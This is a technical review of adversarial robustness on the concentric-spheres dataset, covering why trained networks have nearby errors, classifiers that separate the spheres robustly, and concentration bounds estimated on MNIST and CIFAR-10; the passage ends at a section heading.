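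Their formula is easier to follow if we split the trained network's output into two parts, f(x) = g(x) + b. The function g has no bias, so multiplying x by a positive number multiplies g(x) by the same number, and b is the constant the network adds. The training target is +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one, so a positive output means the inner sphere.

The infinitely wide network fits its training points exactly. For an inner radius of 1 and an outer radius of R, the outputs at the projected points follow in two steps:

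1. At an inner training point, the output is 1, so g = 1 − b. Moving the point to the outer sphere multiplies g by R, and the output becomes R − (R − 1)b. The network classifies the projected point correctly if this is negative, which requires b > R/(R − 1).
2. At an outer training point, the output is −1, so g = −1 − b. Moving the point to the inner sphere divides g by R, and the output becomes [(R − 1)b − 1]/R. The network classifies this point correctly if the result is positive, which requires b > 1/(R − 1).

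Neither condition depends on the direction of the training point. All the projected points of a class therefore become correct at the same value of b, and accuracy on the projected training set can take only three values. If q is the probability that a point lies on the inner sphere, the accuracy is 0 when b is below 1/(R − 1), 1 − q when b is between the two thresholds, and 1 when b is above R/(R − 1). The middle value is 1 − q because the points that started on the outer sphere become correct at the lower threshold.

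Bachmann and colleagues tested radii of 1 and 1.11, for which the thresholds are 1/0.11 ≈ 9.09 and 1.11/0.11 ≈ 10.09. The table shows the outputs at projected points for several values of b (own calculations).

| Constant b | Inner training point moved outwards (should be negative) | Outer training point moved inwards (should be positive) | Accuracy on the projected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.11 | −0.90 | 0 |
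| 8 | +0.23 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 9.5 | +0.07 | +0.04 | 1 − q |
| 12 | −0.21 | +0.29 | 1 |
| 19.18 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 1 |

The row for b = 8 shows how a network can be accurate on new points and still get the whole projected set wrong. The network classifies both crossing points in a direction correctly if the value of g there, on the unit sphere, is between −8 and −7.21. In the directions of the inner training points g is −7, and in those of the outer ones it is −8.11, so both values are just outside the range, on opposite sides. A new direction is nearly perpendicular to every training point, so g there should be close to the average, about −7.6, which is within the range (own calculations).

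The same numbers give the bent boundary that Nagarajan and Kolter drew. Along a ray, the network's prediction switches from inner to outer at distance −b/g from the center. For a new direction with g = −7.6, this distance is 1.05, between the spheres. It is 1.14 in the direction of an inner training point, beyond the outer sphere, and 0.99 in the direction of an outer training point, inside the inner sphere.

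### Sample size and the initial bias

The constant b depends on the amount of training data and on the scale of the network's initial output bias, which Bachmann and colleagues drew at random with standard deviation β. Among the functions that fit the training points, kernel regression picks the one with the smallest norm, and a constant b adds b²/β² to the squared norm. When β is small, a large b increases the norm more than bending g around each training point does, but when β is large, b adds almost nothing.

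More training data also raises b, because the penalty for bending g around individual points grows with the number of points, while a single constant serves all of them. Bachmann and colleagues calculated this growth for an averaged version of the kernel with equal numbers of points in each class. As the number of training points goes to infinity, b approaches (R + 1)/(R − 1), whatever the network's depth. This is also the constant in the best possible solution. The function that depends only on a point's length, and falls linearly from +1 at length 1 to −1 at length R, has this constant and crosses zero halfway between the spheres (own calculation).

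The limit lies above both thresholds, so the effect should disappear with enough data. The required constant depends strongly on the gap. The table applies the formulas to the radii used in four papers, for networks trained to output +1 or −1 (own calculations).

| Radii | First threshold | Second threshold | Limit with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 (Nagarajan and Kolter) | 10 | 11 | 21 |
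| 1 and 1.11 (Bachmann and colleagues) | 9.09 | 10.09 | 19.18 |
| 1 and 1.3 (Gilmer and colleagues) | 3.33 | 4.33 | 7.67 |
| 1 and 10 (Jacobsen and colleagues) | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.22 |

In Bachmann and colleagues' experiments with spheres in 100 dimensions, accuracy on the projected training set jumped from 0 to 1 − q and then to 1 as the training set grew, at the sample sizes their formula predicted. Networks with all layers trainable needed more data than those with only the last layer trainable, because their constant grew more slowly.

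With the training set size fixed where the effect was strong, raising β produced the same jumps and also improved accuracy on new points. The benefit is limited because b can't exceed a value that depends on the training set, so with a very small training set, b might not reach the thresholds at any β.

Real networks have finite width, so Bachmann and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units by gradient descent on squared error, varying the size of the initial output bias. Accuracy on the projected training set showed the same jumps.

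### Is the effect a flaw of neural networks?

Based on their result, Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that gradient descent in general finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations that depend on the training set. The large-scale simplicity would explain the good accuracy. A network would then be the sum of a clean part and a noisy part, and it might be possible to prove guarantees for the clean part alone.

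Bachmann and colleagues tried to separate a clean part of the kernel regression solution from the part that causes errors. The solution is a sum of components, one for each pattern in the similarities between training points, and they kept only the component that best matched the labels. It classified the training points and new points perfectly, but it still failed on the projected training set when there was little data, and it improved only slowly with more. None of the other combinations they tried did better. This suggests that the clean part has the same fault as the full solution, which only a larger output bias removed.

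They concluded that the effect comes from data in which the label depends only on length. A ReLU network with little bias responds mainly to direction, which contains no information about the label here. They argued that Nagarajan and Kolter's finding may not apply to datasets where direction matters, and that it does not point to a deeper problem with neural networks or their training.

The mathematics supports this for networks that have no biases in their hidden layers and are trained to minimise squared error. Nagarajan and Kolter minimised cross-entropy, so the theory explains the pattern in their results but does not strictly cover their network. A perfect score on the projected training set also shows only that the network is correct at those N points, and it may still have errors elsewhere on the sphere that a gradient search would find.

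### Directions that change the class but not the output

The ideal classifier for the spheres ignores a point's direction and responds only to its length. A network can fail by responding to direction, as the networks with too little bias do, or by ignoring some of the coordinates that contribute to length. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) call the second fault excessive invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the true class changes.

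They gave the example of a classifier that ignores only the last coordinate, whereas the one in their 2019 paper ignored ten. The example classifier made no errors on millions of test points, yet changing the last coordinate alone moves any inner point to the outer sphere without affecting the output. For radii of 1 and 1.3, the last coordinate of a typical inner point has to grow to about 0.83, while the shortest distance to the outer sphere is only 0.3 (own calculation). A defence that only guards against small shifts would not cover such a large change.

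The invertible network from the same paper, whose weakness on the spheres was described earlier, had four blocks of layers and no batch normalisation. It turned its 100 input coordinates into 100 final values but predicted the class from only two of them, one for each class. After ten passes through 500,000 training points, it classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly.

The second classifier was a ReLU network with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, trained only on the other 98 values. It also reached 100% accuracy on the training and held-out points. Jacobsen and colleagues argued that the first network's weakness was not due to a lack of training data, because the second network did not share it.

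They blamed the weakness of cross-entropy described earlier. Once the two values the network uses are enough to identify the label on ordinary data, nothing encourages it to move the remaining relevant variation into them.

The choice of radii makes the fault easier to produce. With spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions, a classifier that adds up the squares of only 20 coordinates would make fewer than one error in 10 billion on either sphere (own calculation), so the data put almost no pressure on a network to use the other 80. Jacobsen and colleagues also showed the second classifier's resistance only in the plane built to expose the first, and did not search for its own blind spots.

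They cite Gilmer and colleagues as observing that networks on the spheres learn to ignore up to 60% of the relevant dimensions. But that figure came from a calculation on a simplified model that uses only some of the coordinates, not from a trained network.

### Too few hidden units

The quadratic network of Tang and colleagues had only 90 hidden units, so it ignored ten of its 100 input directions however long it trained. Moving a point from the inner sphere (radius 0.8) to the outer sphere (radius 1.0) along those directions alone takes a shift of about 0.65, more than three times the direct distance of 0.2 (own calculation).

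Tang and colleagues treat such moves as a separate kind of attack and write that small shifts that fool this network without changing the true class are hard to find. This distinction is less clear on the spheres, because the points they reached are also errors on the outer sphere. If the network weights its 90 directions evenly, a typical outer point is about 0.3 from such an error along the sphere (own calculation).

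They also sketched a version of the attack for networks whose unused directions are not known in advance. At each step, the attacker takes the outward direction, removes the part that would change the output, and moves along what remains. This works on any network whose gradient does not point exactly along the radius, even if the network ignores no direction completely. It should also work on the first ReLU network of Gilmer and colleagues, whose nearest errors off the sphere were roughly 30 degrees from straight outwards. If the gradient kept that angle, a path about 0.6 long would lead from the inner to the outer sphere with no change in the output (own calculation).

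### Which cause fits the first ReLU network

The first network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18. Any explanation of its errors has to account for both measurements.

A missing output bias can't explain these errors, because the error rate would then be 50%. An output bias that is too small is also a poor explanation. The gap between the spheres is wider than in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, so the constant that the theory requires is only about 40% as large. The effect also shrinks with more data, and this network was trained on hundreds of times more. It had about 33 training points per weight, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter's network had more than 1,500 weights per point, so this network had far less capacity to bend its boundary around each training point separately. Batch normalisation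 also adds constants in its hidden layers that the theory leaves out.

None of this rules out the cause. Checking how the network labels its own projected training points would show whether it has the fault, but Gilmer and colleagues do not report this test, which was introduced the year after their paper.

A shortage of units does not cause the errors either, because the first layer has 1,000 units for 500 dimensions and can respond to every direction.

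Directions that the network learned to ignore, or to weigh too lightly, fit the measurements much better. Consider a classifier that adds up the squares of 330 of the 500 coordinates and assigns a point to the outer sphere when the sum is above 0.817. I chose these numbers so that a typical inner point is 0.18 from the nearest error on the sphere. The other results follow without further adjustment (own calculations):

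- Its error rate is about 2 in a billion on the inner sphere and 9 in a billion on the outer one, so a test on 20 million points would usually find no errors.
- If the shift can leave the sphere, the nearest point labelled as outer is 0.091 away and has length 1.08. Gilmer and colleagues measured 0.0796 and 1.07.
- In a plane spanned by two ignored coordinates, it labels every point as inner, at any length. This matches the slice in which the ReLU network misclassified the whole outer circle.

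The match does not show that the network ignored 170 directions outright, because an ellipsoid that gives some directions too much weight and others too little would produce similar figures. The slices show that the network gave too little weight to the directions the attack found, but not how many such directions there are.

Cross-entropy loss may explain why training leaves such weights uncorrected. Once the network's average loss on new points had fallen below 10⁻⁹, ordinary points gave almost no gradient, and the points that would have revealed the fault were too rare to appear in the sample. But the loss can't be the whole reason, because the 1,000-unit quadratic network minimised the same loss on unlimited data and was left with no errors. That network can only represent ellipsoids centred on the origin, whereas the ReLU network has to build a round boundary out of flat pieces, and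 nothing in its design makes it treat all directions alike.

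## Classifiers that separate the spheres robustly

The errors described so far come from particular networks and training runs and are not inherent to the task. The ideal boundary at length 1.15 has no errors near the data, a quadratic network trained on unlimited data found an error-free ellipsoid, and a larger output bias removes the errors at the projected training points. Researchers have also studied methods quite unlike an ordinary network that can separate the spheres. Each assumes a dense sample, a suitable distance threshold, an accurate classifier to start from, or units that can square their inputs.

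### Nearest neighbours need a dense sample

Two 2018 papers seem to disagree about the nearest-neighbour classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, by Garg, Sharan, Zhang and Valiant, gives the spheres as a case where it fails, because outer points lie closer to inner training points than to each other. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the classifier is robust if the training points are dense enough.

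Their proof is short. For radii of 1 and 1.3, it goes as follows for a point q that an attacker has moved up to ε away from the outer sphere:

1. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so q is at least 0.3 − ε from every inner training point.
2. Suppose that every point of the outer sphere has an outer training point within distance δ. Then q has one within ε + δ.
3. The outer training point is the closer one if ε + δ is below 0.3 − ε, so δ must be below 0.3 − 2ε.

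The same argument works for points near the inner sphere. Without an attack, training points within 0.3 of every point are therefore enough.

This condition covers the worst case, in which an inner training point lies directly below q. A random training set can be sparser. If both spheres have the same number of training points, the closest one on each sphere makes about the same angle θ with a new outer point. The squared distance from the new point is 1 + R² − 2R cos θ to the inner training point and 2R²(1 − cos θ) to the outer one, so the outer one is closer when cos θ exceeds (R + 1)/(2R), which is 0.885 for R = 1.3. The new point therefore needs an outer training point within about 28 degrees, or a distance of 0.62.

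The table shows how many training points this takes. The middle column is the number per sphere at which a new point on the outer sphere has, on average, one neighbour within 28 degrees. The last column is a lower limit on the number needed to put a training point within 0.3 of every point on the outer sphere (own calculations).

| Dimension n | Points per sphere for a typical outer point | Points on the outer sphere for the guarantee |
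|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 75 |
| 10 | 6,700 | 4 million |
| 30 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 10³⁴ | 5 × 10⁶⁴ |
| 500 | 10¹⁶⁷ | 10³²¹ |

Each added dimension roughly doubles the number in the middle column and quadruples the number in the last. Gilmer and colleagues trained their first ReLU network on 50 million points, which would be enough for nearest neighbours in about 20 dimensions (own calculation).

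The two papers therefore agree that nearest neighbours would succeed in 500 dimensions only with a sample too large for anyone to collect. By the standard of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, any dataset that could be collected under-samples the spheres.

Their own experiments used data with very few intrinsic dimensions. One dataset consisted of two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3 and 1,000 training points on each, placed in spaces with up to hundreds of extra dimensions. Ordinary networks became easier to attack as the number of extra dimensions grew, while a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the same adversarial examples almost perfectly. This was a mild test, because those examples were built to fool the networks. On MNIST, an attack aimed at nearest-neighbour classifiers fooled them.

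Not every learner needs dense data to separate the spheres robustly. The quadratic network reached a perfect boundary with 50 million points in 500 dimensions because it applies one set of coefficients to the whole sphere. A training point in one direction therefore also affects its answers in directions where it has no data. Nearest-neighbour classifiers cannot generalise this way.

### A graph of distances

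Garg and colleagues built a robust classifier from the same distances that make nearest neighbours fail. They looked for robust features, which are numbers computed from a data point that vary across the dataset but hardly change when an attacker moves the point slightly. Their general method builds a graph from the training data, and they use the spheres as an example of a dataset on which it provably works.

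For the spheres, the method has the following steps:

1. Take N training points from each sphere and set a threshold T = √2 + 2ε, where ε = (R − 1)/8 is the largest shift the attacker may make. For R = 1.3, ε is 0.0375 and T is about 1.49.
2. Link every pair of points closer together than T. Two inner points are about 1.41 apart, so they get a link. Pairs with at least one outer point are about 1.64 or 1.84 apart, so they don't. The inner points form a clique, in which every point has a link to every other, and the outer points stay isolated.
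3. Write down the graph's Laplacian, a matrix L with each point's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every linked pair. If v assigns a number to each point, then vᵀLv is the sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all links. Eigenvectors of L with small eigenvalues therefore assign similar numbers to linked points.
4. Use these numbers as features and train a simple classifier on them.

The general method uses the second eigenvector as the feature, since the first is constant and carries no information. The second eigenvector alone isn't enough for the spheres, because the graph has N + 1 separate parts, the inner clique and N isolated outer points. Any vector v that is constant on each part gives vᵀLv = 0, so the eigenvalue zero occurs N + 1 times, and the second eigenvector could single out just one outer point. The theorem for the spheres uses the first N + 1 eigenvectors together.

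To compute the features of a new point, the method adds the point to the graph, projects the old eigenvectors onto the corresponding space for the enlarged graph, and uses the new point's entries as its features. Suppose an old eigenvector is 1 at every inner training point and 0 elsewhere. A new inner point joins the clique, and the projection averages over the clique, so the point gets N/(N + 1). A new outer point has no links and gets 0 (own calculation).

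By the theorem, this separation survives every shift of up to ε for all but a fraction of points of order N·e^(−cn), where c is a positive constant that depends on the radii. This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − N²e^(−cn) over the choice of training set. For R = 1.3, the guaranteed shift is 0.0375, a quarter of the largest possible margin.

The cap bound is consistent with this result. For half of the points on a sphere to be at least 0.0375 from the nearest error, the error rate must be below about 10⁻⁴ at n = 10,000 and below about 10⁻³² at n = 100,000 (own calculations). An error rate that shrinks exponentially with n can meet this requirement.

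Garg and colleagues ran no experiment on the spheres, and their theorem doesn't give the constant c. At n = 500, the distances still vary too much for step 2 to hold cleanly. With 1,000 inner training points and a threshold of 1.49, about 0.7% of inner pairs are not linked, and about 2% of new outer points are linked to at least one inner point. One link is enough to join an outer point to the inner cluster, and a shift of 0.0375 could create one for roughly 60% of outer points. At n = 1,000, that share falls below 1% (own calculations).

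More training data makes this worse, because every extra inner point adds a chance of an accidental link. The theorem holds only when N is small compared with an exponential in n, whereas the nearest-neighbour method requires N to be exponentially large. The spectral method works because the sample is sparse and nearly all pairs of points on the same sphere are about the same distance apart.

The paper's experiments used 11,000 MNIST images. A linear classifier on 20 spectral features did better than an adversarially trained network when the shifts were large. Garg and colleagues computed the attacks against the network and then applied them to the spectral classifier, because computing gradients through the eigenvectors takes a great deal of time. They warned that stronger attacks might reduce the spectral classifier's accuracy. They also acknowledged the computation needed to measure the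 distance between every pair of points and find eigenvectors of the resulting matrix.

### A robust classifier from an accurate one

In *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, Głuch and Urbanke (2019) start from any classifier f with a low error rate and use it to label whole regions of space. The simplest version of this idea is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among f's answers on many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

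Noise causes trouble on the spheres because it makes points longer. In 500 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.03 per coordinate moves a typical inner point from length 1 to about 1.20. The ideal classifier would call most of the noisy copies outer points, so the vote would misclassify the inner sphere (own calculation). Głuch and Urbanke therefore let only points from the data distribution vote, and they fix the voting regions in advance:

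1. Cut the space at random into cells less than 0.3 across. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so no cell contains points of both classes.
2. Give every point in a cell the label that f assigns to most of the data in that cell.

A cell gets the wrong label only if f is wrong on at least half of the data in it. The new classifier's error rate is therefore at most twice that of f, wherever f's errors occur.

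An attacker has to push a point out of its cell to change its label, so only points near a cell wall are at risk. Głuch and Urbanke use ball carving to keep the walls away from most points. This method places centres throughout the space, draws one random radius for all of them, and goes through the centres in random order, assigning each one the part of its ball that no earlier centre has been assigned. The probability that a wall passes within ε of a given point is at most proportional to nε. The adversarial risk for shifts of up to ε is then at most 2μ + O(nε), where μ is the error rate of f.

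#### The distance from the optimum

Głuch and Urbanke compare their method with the best classifier whose error rate is at least μ, whose errors form a cap. They exclude the ideal classifier because a method with access only to f can't reasonably be expected to remove all of f's errors. They conclude that, for a target adversarial risk η, the shift their method can withstand is smaller than the optimal one by a factor of at most about log(η/μ)/(η − 2μ) in any dimension.

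This calculation assumes that widening a cap by ε multiplies its measure by about (1 + ε)ⁿ, which looks wrong. At n = 500 and ε = 0.01, that factor is 145, so a cap covering 1% of the sphere would grow to cover more than the whole sphere. The Gaussian approximation gives growth from 1% to about 1.8%. Because caps grow more slowly than assumed, the best classifier withstands larger shifts, and the gap between it and the constructed classifier grows like √n instead of staying constant (own calculation).

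The guaranteed shift is also very small in absolute terms. For f with an error rate of 10⁻⁷, a target adversarial risk of 1% and n = 500, the proof's constants guarantee robustness only to shifts of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. An optimal cap arrangement with the same error rate would be robust to shifts of about 0.14 (own calculations). The construction could perform better than guaranteed, but Głuch and Urbanke did not test it on the spheres.

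The method is also hard to use in practice, because finding the majority label in a cell requires data points from that cell, though they can be unlabelled. Cells less than 0.3 across can each hold at most about 10⁻³²¹ of the outer sphere, so there are at least 10³²¹ of them (own calculation), and an ordinary sample would leave almost every cell empty. Nearest neighbours has a similar sampling problem. Someone who knows the distribution could generate points inside a chosen cell, but for this dataset that requires already knowing where the spheres are. Głuch and Urbanke also suggest voting with points spread uniformly over the cell, which needs no data, but they have no proof for that version.

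### One quadratic neuron and many flat pieces

The quadratic network of Gilmer and colleagues used 1,000 hidden units, but a single unit of a slightly different kind is enough. Fan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *One Neuron Saved Is One Neuron Earned*, studied neurons that compute

y = ReLU[(w₁·x + b₁)(w₂·x + b₂) + w₃·(x⊙x) + b₃],

where x⊙x is the vector of squared coordinates. Such a neuron has three weight vectors and three biases, or 1,503 parameters for 500 inputs.

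The neuron separates the spheres when w₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂ are zero, every entry of w₃ is 1, and b₃ is −1.15² = −1.3225. The expression in the square brackets is then the squared length of x minus 1.3225. The neuron outputs 0 on the inner sphere and 0.3675 on the outer sphere, and its boundary is exactly the ideal boundary (own calculation). Other radii only require a different b₃.

A ReLU network's decision boundary is made of flat pieces, so it can't be round. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used this to prove that the number of pieces needed on concentric spheres grows exponentially with the dimension, and without limit as the required margin approaches the maximum. Their proof uses the wrong radius for one surface, but there is a simpler way to derive the result. A flat piece that fits between spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 covers at most a cap with an angular radius of 39.7 degrees, as seen from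 the centre. At n = 500, such a cap is about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁹ of the sphere, so an error-free boundary needs at least 5 × 10⁹⁸ flat pieces. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 raises this to about 3 × 10²⁰⁰ (own calculations).

These numbers look prohibitive but aren't, because a network gets a huge number of pieces from combinations of its units. A single layer of 1,000 ReLU units can divide a 500-dimensional space into as many as 5 × 10³⁰⁰ regions. An error-free ReLU network of moderate size can even be written down directly (own construction):

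- Replace the square of each coordinate with a function made of straight segments that meets the parabola at 0, ±0.049, ±0.14, ±0.40, ±1.14 and ±3.2. This takes ten ReLU units per coordinate, or 5,000 in total.
- The segments never go below the parabola, so the sum over all coordinates is at least 1.69 everywhere on the outer sphere.
- On the inner sphere, the segments add at most about 0.61 to the true sum of 1, so the total never exceeds 1.61.

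A threshold of 1.65 therefore separates the two spheres without error. The difference between one quadratic neuron and 5,000 ReLU units is an upper limit, since a smaller ReLU network might also work. The ReLU networks in the experiments had layers of 1,000 or 2,000 units, so a ReLU network not much larger than these can solve the task perfectly.

Fan and colleagues asked whether quadratic networks had done well on several tasks because of their extra parameters or because of what each neuron can express. They proved, for example, that two quadratic neurons can multiply two numbers exactly, whereas the ReLU construction they compare against only approximates the product and needs more parameters as the permitted error shrinks. In their experiments, the advantage of quadratic networks depended on the task, and they recommend these networks for images with many round shapes, such as cells and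 leaves.

### How much of the answer is built in

One objection to these methods is that they succeed because their designers built the solution into them. This is largely true of the quadratic neuron, because the sum of squared coordinates alone determines the label. The objection doesn't count against Fan and colleagues, who asked what such a neuron can represent.

A model that can represent the answer also won't necessarily learn it. The 500 entries of w₃ are free parameters, and unequal values make the decision boundary an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. Bekasov and Murray trained a model with the same squared coordinates on 1,000 points, and it made confident errors on the data manifold. Such a model still has to learn how much weight to give each square, and a small training set is not enough to determine those weights.

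The spectral method's threshold of √2 + 2ε comes from the known radii, but anyone with the training points could choose a similar value without knowing the radii or the labels. The distances between training points cluster around 1.41, 1.64 and 1.84, and the threshold only has to fall between the first two. The method uses labels only to train the final classifier.

A point of length r is typically √(r² + 1) from an inner training point, which equals the threshold of 1.49 when r is about 1.10. A shorter point is linked to most of the inner training points, and a longer one is linked to fewer than half (own calculation). The method thus measures length indirectly, which works only because random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular.

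The construction of Głuch and Urbanke uses the gap between the classes to set the size of its cells. It does not assume that the classes are spheres, which is one reason its guarantee is so weak. Nearest neighbours use neither the gap nor the shape, and they need the 10¹⁶⁷ points in the table.

All four approaches also measure shifts by Euclidean length, and a different measure would change which boundary is best. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved this on the spheres for attackers who can shift each coordinate by up to a fixed amount. At n = 500, the best boundary against these attackers is about 0.033 from the inner sphere where a coordinate axis meets it, compared with 0.15 for the best boundary against Euclidean attackers. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks to withstand per-coordinate shifts and found that Euclidean attacks on these networks became more effective as the dimension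 rose.

However, the conflict seems to be concentrated near the axes. In a typical direction, where all the coordinates are small, the best per-coordinate boundary is at a length of about 1.14, almost the same as the Euclidean one (own calculation). In 500 dimensions, random data points practically never lie near an axis, so a training set would contain almost no evidence of the difference.

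## What the spheres can and cannot say about real data

The cap bound depends on the data being spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs and handwriting are not. Gilmer and colleagues therefore asked whether a similar bound could hold for real datasets. They noted that the spheres are closely related to a Gaussian cloud of points, and thought a similar theorem plausible for a Gaussian stretched in some directions, as long as enough directions have a large variance. They then tested the idea on MNIST.

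### A region of errors far from most digits

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Without a formula for the distribution of handwritten digits, it would be very difficult to prove that every region containing 1% of the digits is close to most digits. Gilmer and colleagues therefore looked for a counterexample, a region that contains 1% of the digits but lies far from the rest.

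A random 1% of the images would not do, because they are isolated points and a newly written digit would almost never coincide with one. The region needs real extent, so they used a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. On the spheres, a half-space cuts out a cap. They built the region as follows:

1. Find the direction in which the training images vary most, using principal component analysis.
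2. Cut the space at right angles to that direction, at the point where 1% of the training images lie beyond the cut.
3. Use the test images to measure how many lie beyond the cut and how far the average image is from it.

The table compares this half-space with two trained networks and with a half-space along a direction of low variance.

| Error set on MNIST | Error rate | Average distance to the nearest error |
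|---|---|---|
| Half-space along the direction of greatest variance | 1% | 6.59 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | about 5.0 |
| Half-space along a direction of low variance | 0.01% | 0.084 |

Any upper limit on the distance to errors that holds for every error set of 1% must be at least 6.59, five times the 1.3 measured for the plain network. The plain network's errors are therefore closer than its error rate requires, so their closeness must come from where they are located.

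The adversarially trained network supports this, because it makes twice as many errors as the plain one, yet its nearest errors are almost four times farther from the data. Gilmer and colleagues had concluded that on the spheres, a significant gain in robustness was possible only by lowering the error rate, but on MNIST adversarial training achieved such a gain without lowering the error rate. The distance of 5.0 comes from attacks that can miss the nearest error, so Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller.

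The last row shows the opposite extreme. Its errors are 100 times rarer than those of the first half-space but 78 times closer. On a sphere, all half-spaces with the same error rate have the same average distance to the nearest error, so this contrast cannot arise.

The half-space of 6.59 is not the error set of any trained model. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that future work investigate whether a stronger bound holds for the error sets that machine-learning models naturally produce.

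### Why stretched data differ from a sphere

On the unit sphere, every direction has the same variance, 1/n, which is where the √n in the cap bound comes from. In MNIST, by contrast, the first 100 principal components account for most of the variance.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved a bound for stretched Gaussians. Let s be the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variance. If an error set has measure μ, the share of points within a Euclidean distance ε of it is at least

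Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/s).

A half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance reaches this minimum. Averaging over all distances, as in the derivation of the cap bound, shows that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about s·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). Setting s = 1/√n gives the cap bound again (own calculation). The dimension affects this limit only through s, so adding directions with little variance does not lower it.

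Suppose a Gaussian in 500 dimensions has a total variance of 1, with a tenth of it in a single direction. Then s is 0.32, and the ceiling at a 1% error rate is 0.74 instead of 0.104. The condition Gilmer and colleagues had in mind, large variance in many directions, determines whether the ceiling is small compared with the distances between data points.

MNIST doesn't meet that condition. Its total pixel variance is about 53. If that variance were spread evenly over all 784 directions, the ceiling at a 1% error rate would be about 0.6, which the plain network's 1.3 exceeds. Two random digits are typically about 10 apart, so an error 6.59 away is hardly nearby. On the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the corresponding distance to an error is 0.104, and two random points are typically 1.41 apart (own calculations).

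### Estimates for image datasets

A data distribution is concentrated if every region with a small share of the data has most of the data close to it. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a general way to test this on a dataset. For a given error rate and size of shift, the method searches for a region whose share of the images is at least the error rate and that has the fewest images within the shift's distance. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right after the worst permitted shift. Intrinsic robustness is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier with at least the given error rate could have, and it equals the share of images beyond the shift's distance from that region.

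Nobody can search through all possible regions, and a very flexible region could overfit by winding around the images in the sample. Mahloujifar and colleagues saw this problem when they tried regions defined by a neural network, which did much worse on new images. They therefore used simple shapes, with a union of balls for Euclidean shifts. For shifts that change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of shapes and the number of images grow together, provided that the search finds the best region at each stage. In practice, the search uses a heuristic, which may not find it.

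Mahloujifar and colleagues used boxes to search CIFAR-10 for a region that grows as little as possible when every image within reach is added. They let each pixel shift by up to 8/255 of its range. Their best region grew from 5.9% of the test images to 18.1%, which implied a limit of about 82% on robust accuracy. Prescott and colleagues used half-spaces instead, and their best region grew only from 5.2% to 6.3%, which raised the estimated limit to 93.7%.

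The main reason for the improvement is that half-spaces are much easier to search. Prescott and colleagues checked both methods on a Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where theory gives the exact answer. A region holding 5% of the data must grow to at least 25.95% when every coordinate can shift by one standard deviation. The half-space method found a region that grew to 26.4%, while the best region from the box method grew to 89.8%. When the region had to hold half the data, every region the box method found expanded to include all the points.

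An invented example shows how a half-space can expand so little. Suppose the average brightness of a set of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier gets the brightest 5% wrong. Changing each pixel by up to 8/255 can raise a photograph's average brightness by at most 0.031. If brightness is roughly Gaussian, only about 8% of the photographs are either in the brightest 5% already or close enough to be pushed past its cutoff (own calculation). The increase is small because brightness naturally varies much more than the attacker can change it, even by altering thousands of pixels.

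### What an estimated limit proves

Each estimated limit on robust accuracy comes from one region that a search has found. The region shows that concentration alone cannot force robust accuracy below the estimate. Despite its name, the limit does not show that higher robust accuracy is impossible. A better search can only find a region that expands less, so the estimate can only rise, apart from sampling error, as it did from 82% to 93.7% on the same images.

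The early estimate for MNIST overstated the limit that concentration places on robustness. For shifts of up to 0.3 per pixel, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew from 1.35% to 8.28% of images. They concluded that the leading adversarially trained network, which had a 1.20% error rate and was successfully attacked on 10.70% of images, was close to the intrinsic limit. Prescott and colleagues later found a region that grew only from 1.25% to 1.75%, so the network was not near any limit set by concentration.

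Both groups also noted that the region need not belong to a classifier that anyone could train. Defining a classifier that makes errors on exactly this region requires the true label of every image, which a learning algorithm has to infer from examples. Prescott and colleagues could therefore conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing image classifiers, but they could not conclude that a classifier with 93.7% robust accuracy can be trained.

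### Data in separate regions

The searches with balls and boxes were based on the assumption that images from different classes form dense clusters with space between them. If all classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each point to the nearest class region makes no errors on the data, even when points are shifted by up to ε. The two spheres satisfy this condition, and the ideal boundary gives such a classifier.

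Clustering can also keep most images far from a classifier's errors. If a class consists of 100 small, equally sized groups of images, all far apart, a classifier that gets one whole group wrong has a 1% error rate on that class. The other 99% of images are still as far from an error as the groups are from each other, whatever the dimension (own example). An error set on a single connected sphere has no such gap around it.

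The MNIST results are consistent with this picture. For Euclidean shifts of 3.16, the half-space method of Gilmer and colleagues gave a region that grew from 1.18% to 9.73%. The union of balls that Mahloujifar and colleagues found grew from 1.02% to only 4.15%. On CIFAR-10 the two methods were about equally good.

Knowing that such a classifier exists isn't enough to find one, because applying the nearest-region rule requires knowing the regions. The condition can also fail at the edges of real classes. Kindermans and Staats (2022) pointed out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 1 can be indistinguishable.

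### Errors where labels are uncertain

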